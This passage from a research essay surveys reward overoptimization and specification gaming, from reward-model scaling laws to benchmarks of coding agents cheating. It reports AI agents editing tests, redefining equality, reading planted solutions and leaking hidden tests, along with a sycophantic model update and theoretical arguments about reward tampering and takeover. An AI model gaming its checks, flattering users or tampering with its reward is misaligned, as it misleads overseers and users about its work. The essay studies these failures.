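If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (purely illustrative values), the gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, more than 40 times as many, the gain falls only slightly, to 1.16. Under the formula, the whole gain disappears at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take almost 200 billion answers per question.

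Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats. If β falls by a quarter, to 0.3, the peak moves to about 106 nats. Predicting when training should stop therefore requires knowing the coefficients quite precisely, and the fact that the proxy is imperfect isn't enough to derive them.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For one riddle in the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Most people would disagree with that ranking, so the gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgment. Gao and colleagues list this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation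 of their study.

There is also some evidence from real human preference data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. However, the second reward model isn't a direct measure of quality either.

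### What the limit argument could not predict

Someone reasoning from perfect maximizers in 2020 would have correctly predicted that gold reward eventually falls. But the claim that more optimization makes results worse was wrong for the first part of every gold-reward curve, where the improvement in results makes RLHF useful. They also could not have predicted from perfect maximizers where the peak would be or how steeply gold reward would then fall, which depend on several things that Gao and colleagues measured.

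Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant as the proxy grew, while β shrank smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices.

The size of the language model being optimized had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If overoptimization is what a strong optimizer does to a weak proxy, the larger policy's gold reward should have peaked sooner. The result therefore counts against a simple version of the directional claim, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak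 evidence about much larger models.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 percent.

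Their formula comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum reflects how far the policy may move, and the second reflects how much can be learned from the comparisons. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further has no guaranteed benefit. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only logarithmically with the amount of data, which is practical guidance that the limit argument doesn't provide.

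The close fit is not decisive evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explains 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward, but plain log M explains 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy very slightly better. Aouad and colleagues also used no reinforcement learning or human labels. They did test the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and found the same slow growth.

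### Why the true reward turns

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both follow normal distributions, and both have a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues show that among answers with proxy reward u, the average gold reward is then

u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain in proxy reward is a real gain in quality. The gold reward rises less than the proxy, but it never falls.

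Limited data alone doesn't explain overoptimization either. An ideal reward model would score each answer at its average true reward given all the comparison data. Aouad and colleagues use such a model in one of their proofs, where any policy chosen using it earns, on average, exactly the true reward the model predicts. An answer unlike anything in the data would get an average score. Overoptimization therefore requires a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers too generously.

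Gao and colleagues suspect that a pattern that holds in the reward model's training data fails to hold outside it. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model learned from, it may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. They report seeing optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation for why optimizing a reward can improve results at first and then make them worse. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The frequencies for all possible policies form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines the direction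 in which its return increases fastest.

In a two-dimensional version, a robot can vary how much it scrubs, x, and how much bleach it uses, y, each from 0 to 1. The proxy is x + 0.5y, but bleach does damage, so the true reward is x − 0.5y. If the robot starts with both at zero and raises the proxy as fast as possible, it increases x twice as quickly as y, and the true reward rises to 0.75 at x = 1 and y = 0.5. It can't scrub any more after that, so it can raise the proxy only by using more bleach, which lowers the true reward to 0.5 at y = 1.

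In general, if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward must rise at first. Each time the path hits a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is smaller. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably ends training before the true reward falls.

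They also found that true reward dropped at some stage in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points from small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. They write in the introduction that the effect occurs "with high probability", which seems too strong for 19.3 percent. The share depends on how they generated the proxies, some of which were very similar to the true reward, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. But it shows that an imperfect proxy often does no harm even when the optimization is nearly perfect.

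### Can a KL penalty prevent the fall?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a KL penalty to keep the policy away from the limit had the same effect as stopping training early. Runs with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the curve. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization even at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so differences in setup may explain the disagreement.

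Kwa and colleagues found that whether the KL penalty can guarantee good results depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. When the heavy tail comes from errors and not from true quality, such a policy may be no better than the starting one.

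For example, suppose an error larger than x occurs with probability 1/x². Errors above one million then occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy could produce them once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs would be no better than before.

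By contrast, when errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty λ shrinks toward zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. Under these conditions, a policy that fully optimizes an imperfect proxy still does well.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would score extremely highly. Producing the best one in 1 percent of outputs would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about catastrophic errors in the two models. They don't rule out the ordinary rise and fall in quality, because the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and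 colleagues think real errors are not.

The heavy-tail result also shows only that these nearly unchanged policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find one.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied the path of training instead of its endpoint. They analyzed *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest and which engineers use for most reinforcement learning on language models. In their simplest case, each output y has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability. This score grows at the rate

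π(y)·(r(y) − average reward)

where r is the proxy reward. Because of the factor π(y), outputs that are rare under the current policy gain probability slowly, however high their reward.

In the three-answer example, the worst answer has the highest proxy reward but starts with a probability of 2 percent. At the beginning of training, the best answer's score grows about 20 times as fast as the worst answer's. More generally, Shang and colleagues proved that if the proxy is wrong only about sufficiently rare outputs, training on it for a given time produces almost the same policy as training on the true reward. Unless the misjudged output is truly the best one, an error also tends to be harmless if the mistaken proxy reward is below the policy's initial average, because training moves away from that output.

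Some errors in a reward model help training. Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer 0.1 percent of the time and a mediocre one 10 percent of the time, with true rewards of 1 and 0.8, while all other answers get −1. The mediocre answer's score initially grows about 90 times as fast as the excellent one's, so the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this, and the policy goes directly to the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer starts out rare enough.

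These results weaken specific predictions based on the limit by showing that a proxy's largest error may not matter within a realistic training run. They don't contradict the claim about the endpoint, because the guarantee for rare outputs covers a fixed training time, and for longer training it holds only for rarer outputs. The proofs also assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network. In a real language model, training on common answers changes the probability of similar rare ones. For instance, a reward model that overrates length overrates many common answers a little, and training can gradually shift the model toward long answers that were once very rare.

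Shang and colleagues also trained four language models against 13 reward models each and scored the results with a separate gold model. The standard test of a reward model, how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly, correlated only weakly with the improvement in gold reward. A revised measure that ignores probably harmless errors usually did better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. So even measuring a reward model's errors directly is currently a poor way to predict the results of training against it.

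### Overoptimization in recent systems

The same rise and fall has appeared with newer kinds of grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports experiments in which a policy was rewarded for meeting the criteria on a written checklist. In one run on medical questions, the gold score on a separate, harder set of questions peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

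The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality also degrades under methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but often did worse than the simpler ones when researchers used them to train a policy.

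The learned flaws can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because of quirks in the reward model, and others that write long, confident answers that aren't more helpful. A person could have predicted that the reward model would have some flaw, but probably not that it would favor apologies.

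Engineers also try to keep training from reaching the limit. They can stop early, penalize KL divergence, or retrain the reward model on new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance d over k rounds of retraining adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward. The survey reports that retraining slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less. A released assistant that shows no sign of collapse is therefore weak evidence against the endpoint claim, because its developers probably tried to stop training before results got worse.

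They don't always succeed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it extremely *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

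This fits the limit argument's general warning, because a measure of user approval became part of the target and the model became more agreeable and less honest. But it isn't a clear case of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI changed the proxy itself. The update may have been worse because the new mixture of rewards was worse, not because training optimized the old one for too long. Distinguishing these explanations would require measurements of true quality at several checkpoints of the same training run, which OpenAI's explanation didn't include.

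## Do trained agents exploit flaws in how they are scored?

A learned reward model has errors scattered across countless possible answers. Hand-written scores, such as video game points or automated software tests, usually have a few identifiable flaws, so it is easier to check whether an agent exploits them. A perfect maximizer would use any flaw that scores higher than the intended solution, so the limit prediction is that trained agents will too.

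### The forecast of 2016

Amodei and colleagues expected more reward hacking in more complex systems, just as more complicated programs have more bugs. They reasoned that a complicated agent with many available strategies is more likely to have one that exploits its reward function. They also thought the problem might get worse as reward functions became more complicated and agents acted over longer periods.

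Examples of systems exploiting flaws were already known when the forecast was made. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a time-keeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. Reinforcement learning agents had used glitches to win video games. In ad placement, researchers had studied feedback loops in which popular ads get more space and so become more popular. More examples of this kind therefore do little to test the forecast, which was that gaming grows with complexity.

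### Four early cases

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it from a 2016 blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their team used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. Amodei knew the general problem well, as first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but evidently that wasn't enough to foresee this instance.

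To predict whether circling was optimal, a forecaster would have needed to know how fast the targets return and how long a game lasts, as well as the scoring rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the course takes 100 seconds, earns 1,000 points and ends the game, while each lap of the lagoon takes 5 seconds and earns 30 points. In a 100-second game, circling earns only 600 points, so the optimal policy finishes the race. In a longer game, circling overtakes finishing after 34 laps, or 170 seconds, and continues to earn points. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that a slightly different layout of targets would probably not have produced the circling.

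In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people determined a robot hand's reward by comparing pairs of video clips and choosing the one in which it looked closer to grasping an object. All the clips showed the scene from one angle, so the hand could appear to grasp the object by hovering between it and the camera, and it learned to do this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Actually grasping the object would presumably have earned the same reward, so hovering may have been easier to learn without scoring any higher.

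The third case comes from battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where separate agents control the units of an army. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some enemies regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of killing the enemies. In experiments without the extra reward for damage, agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently, which raised the reward. Running away was probably not the optimal policy, since a team of perfect players should win more often than the built-in AI, but it was a decent strategy and much easier to learn than fighting.

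In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2020, agents found new flaws to exploit after researchers fixed earlier ones. Two teams of agents played in a simulated world with movable boxes, walls and ramps. At first the world had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. The agents then developed the building and climbing strategies the researchers had hoped for, but they also exploited errors in the simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes into the hiders' shelters, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the corner of the outer wall.

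### What the catalogues can show

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such accounts, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews, publications and blog posts. They fall into five overlapping groups: superhuman play, flawed rewards and scores, gaps in the learning environment, failures of large pretrained models, and scientific discoveries. Some are welcome surprises, such as AlphaGo's move 37, so fewer than 26 are cases of gaming. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a system will misbehave. Co-author Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind also keeps a public list of specification gaming examples, to which other researchers contribute.

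Such collections of anecdotes show that gaming occurs with many algorithms and in many fields, but not how often it occurs, because people rarely report flaws that agents didn't exploit.

Some exploits seem predictable from earlier ones. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, and some became tall and rigid and gained their speed by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced similar body shapes in a different simulator. An evolutionary algorithm found that a six-legged robot could move upside down without using its feet, and years later a humanoid trained by reinforcement learning slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. Anyone who knew the earlier result could have guessed the later one, but they would have been relying on precedent rather than predicting from the optimal policy.

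### Do more capable agents game more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran what seems to be the first systematic test of the directional claim. They used four simulators: road traffic, epidemic policy, the video game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. They defined true rewards and nine flawed proxies for these simulators, trained agents on each proxy, and measured how the true reward changed as they enlarged the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

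| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell with larger networks? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
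| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The directional claim held for five of the nine proxies. The clearest case replaced commute time with average speed. The agent controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other drivers slightly, while large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges, all 20 average 20 meters per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 can drive at 25, which raises the average over all 20 cars to 23.75 even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

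In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this drop a *phase transition*. Someone who had tested only smaller networks would have seen little sign of it.

In two of the five cases, whether larger networks did worse depends heavily on how the true reward is defined. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as worse only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political backlash from acting before the public can see a reason. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assume that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per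 4,200 units or so. It didn't, though many patients would still prefer the larger network's treatment.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Finer control over the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, and more testing for infections had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy was apparently the same one that did no harm when the networks grew, so a flawed proxy that looks safe under one kind of optimization can still fail under another.

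The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of these experiments, even those where gaming occurred, so a good correlation on typical behavior doesn't rule out gaming. The researchers invented the nine proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail.

### Language models and impossible tests

Language-model agents now write and run programs, and automatic tests often determine whether they succeed. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting such tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts one of METR's examples, in which a model replaced the function that tells the time in order to mislead the scoring program. Strictly speaking, this is reward tampering, but researchers usually count both tampering and exploiting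 flawed tests as cheating.

How often agents exploit scoring flaws depends heavily on the task. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication of a METR task in which the agent has to train a model. OpenAI's o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. An explicit rule against copying the finished reference model made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three in ten. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 cheated in only 18 of 789 runs (2.3 percent) across METR's wider collection, and found a rate of 0.7 percent on its own unambiguous programming tasks.

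A low count of exploits may only mean that the tests had few flaws to exploit. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test requires 3. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification.

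Some of the impossible tasks were based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of these when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test inputs, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

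Small changes to the set-up greatly changed how often models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent of the time with one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. With the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33 percent of the time. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 hand the problem to a human reduced its cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero.

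These rates show what a model does when it can pass its tests only by violating the specification. A model in everyday use can usually pass honestly, so the rates don't describe ordinary work.

### Planted answers

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", vulnerabilities introduced deliberately to see whether an agent would exploit them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested recent models in a very similar way. Each of its 89 programming and computer-administration tasks had an added folder containing the reference solution and the test files, and software recorded every access to those files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of them, for five levels of warning.

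| Instruction added to the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 47.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 59.8% | 11.8% | 25.0% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 52.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Do not access solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% | 4.5% |

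The first row probably overstates cheating. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore it, but the note's text, as printed, only lists what the folder contains. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The cheating in the later rows is harder to excuse. GLM-5.2 ran the solution script in one task under the strictest instruction, and reasoned that the rule only banned reading it.

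Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In half of the runs where agents opened the files after the mildest warning, they first did so in the first quarter of the run, so they were often not using the files as a last resort.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the five models, all but Gemini, on two older benchmarks. The four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but their cheating rate on EvilGenie was at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A model's rate of gaming therefore differs from flaw to flaw.

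### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trend

Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR summarizes ability as a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

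The estimate then depends on how one counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which could understate a model's ability because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers robust. It also says the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

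This evidence only partly supports the forecast that gaming becomes more common. GPT-5.6 Sol fits it, and Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher cheating rates on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. But they also found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, avoids inferring any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. That caution seems right, because developers change the training data, the graders and the penalties for cheating along with the size of the model. If gaming falls after such changes, the forecast may still hold for optimization against an unchanged, flawed score, but it no longer predicts what the next model will do.

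*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports exploitable flaws in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, even after the benchmark's makers had spent 404 hours on repairs. One successful fake solution was a table of the 16 queries that appear in the tests.

### Does gaming at test time show anything about optimality?

The cheating rates for language models were measured after training had ended. GPT-5 received no reward for cheating on ImpossibleBench, so the test could not reinforce the behavior. Optimality in training does not determine what a model does in situations that never arose there, so we cannot predict from optimality alone whether it will cheat on a new test. We also have to assume that habits from training carry over.

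These models also don't seem to be maximizing their test scores. A model that did so would cheat on every impossible task whatever the prompt said, but GPT-5's cheating rate on the same tasks ranged from 1 to 92 percent depending on the prompt. This doesn't settle whether such models seek reward, since a reward-seeking model might treat a stern prompt as evidence about what the grader will reward.

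There is some evidence that training causes part of the gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The paper used eight settings, most unrelated to programming. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grader checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested separately, read the grader's code and invented a summary of the missing article.

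In every pair, the second model's rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher than the first's. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others, which would make sense if the models learned the habit on programming tasks and it transferred only partly. But some of the weaker models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase came from greater ability to cheat, not greater willingness. More reasoning at test time raised the rate only slightly on average, and every model gamed less in at least one setting when it reasoned longer.

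Evidence from training bears more directly on the limit argument, because exploiting a flaw during training earns reward. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) trained programming agents for 160 steps, either with flawed tests or with a method that repairs the tests during training. It fixed its measures and success criteria in advance. The rate of nontrivial reward hacking averaged about 37 percent over the run with flawed tests, compared with 0.3 and 0.06 percent with two versions of the repair method. The agents trained with repairs also honestly solved 19 to 20 percent of new tasks, compared with 9.5 percent for those trained with flawed tests.

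The limit argument gets the direction of this difference right, since agents exploited the flaws when doing so raised their scores and almost never did after repairs removed them. It gives no reason to expect 37 percent instead of 5 or 95, and the researchers couldn't have used it to predict which flaws their agents would find first.

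## Do agents take every open route to reward?

A programming agent that memorizes the expected test results leaves the scoring program intact. Theorists who reasoned about ideal agents made an older and stronger prediction. They expected a capable agent to engage in reward tampering, which here means taking over the scoring program, because controlling the score earns at least as much reward as honest work.

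### Why an ideal agent would tamper

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI. They gave each variant a "delusion box", a device that changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses before they reach it. An agent that maximizes reward receives the reward as part of its observations, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

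The agent doesn't know at first whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest cleaning earns a robot 8 of 10 possible points, r̄ is 0.8 and the confidence threshold is about 83 percent. For an agent that expects no reward from honest work, the threshold is only 50 percent.

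The argument works only if P becomes high enough, which Ring and Orseau secure in a footnote saying that the agent is "assumed to have already explored its environment". Most of the later debate is about whether real training meets that condition. Ring and Orseau also argued that an agent built to seek knowledge would not keep using the box, because the box hides the world it is meant to learn about. But they expected agents built to reach a fixed goal, or to predict their own observations, to use the box just as reward maximizers would.

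*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2019) uses causal diagrams to analyze tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. The cleaning robot's camera picture and the memory cell that stores its score both lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues would classify covering the lens as tampering with the reward function's input, and overwriting the score as tampering with the reward function.

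The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may influence another. The paper mainly uses them to describe agent designs with no incentive to tamper, such as an agent that judges every plan by its present reward function and so gains nothing from changing that function. Everitt and colleagues wrote that existing systems "mostly lack the capability for serious tampering", but that tampering may become increasingly common as agents become more capable.

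*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that reward is ambiguous evidence about what people want. If a robot receives high reward whenever the floor is clean, it can conclude that the goal is a clean floor or that the goal is to receive the reward signal. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the robot receives reward whenever it learns that it did well. A cautious robot could cover its camera once to test which hypothesis correctly predicts the resulting reward. The signal hypothesis would, and the robot would then have a reason to secure the signal permanently.

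In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion. In simplified form, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
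4. It can test the competing hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, such as taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Cohen doubts that the assumptions always hold. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably violate assumption 3, because "winning at chess earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer with a memory cell. An agent that cares only about the near future may find experiments not worthwhile, which violates assumption 4. The conclusion that an agent that meets the assumptions would kill everyone to protect its reward concerns agents capable of taking over the world. Cohen explicitly doesn't claim it for human-level systems, so no experiment on present systems can refute it. Experiments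 can still test whether trained agents take control of their reward when they can, which would be a first step toward that outcome.

### Turner's objection

In July 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner challenged the whole line of reasoning. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His argument that training probably won't produce one goes roughly like this:

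1. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. The adjustment builds on what the network was already computing. A robot that earns reward by recognizing trash and picking it up gets better at recognizing trash and picking it up.
3. If considerations about reward played no part in its choices, there is nothing of that kind for the adjustment to strengthen.
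4. A route to reward that the robot never tries produces no reward, so training never strengthens it.
5. Training can therefore produce a robot that knows a button delivers its reward and has no inclination to press the button.

The essay originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner revised this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and now says only that reward changes how likely an action is in a given situation.

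Turner argues that proofs that some algorithms reach an optimal policy don't show that real agents will take every open route to reward, because the proofs require the agent to try everything. He points out that a person following such an algorithm could be forced to become a drug addict. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enormous reward, the algorithm's estimates would eventually direct the person to travel there and take it. Real agents can't explore that thoroughly, since one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

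He also rejects the argument that training selects agents with high reward and so must produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but humans mostly don't try to maximize how many they have. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward in training. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a red door, training selects equally for wanting reward and for wanting to reach red doors.

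### What the policy gradient strengthens

The formula for policy-gradient training shows how much of this follows from the mathematics:

∇J = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

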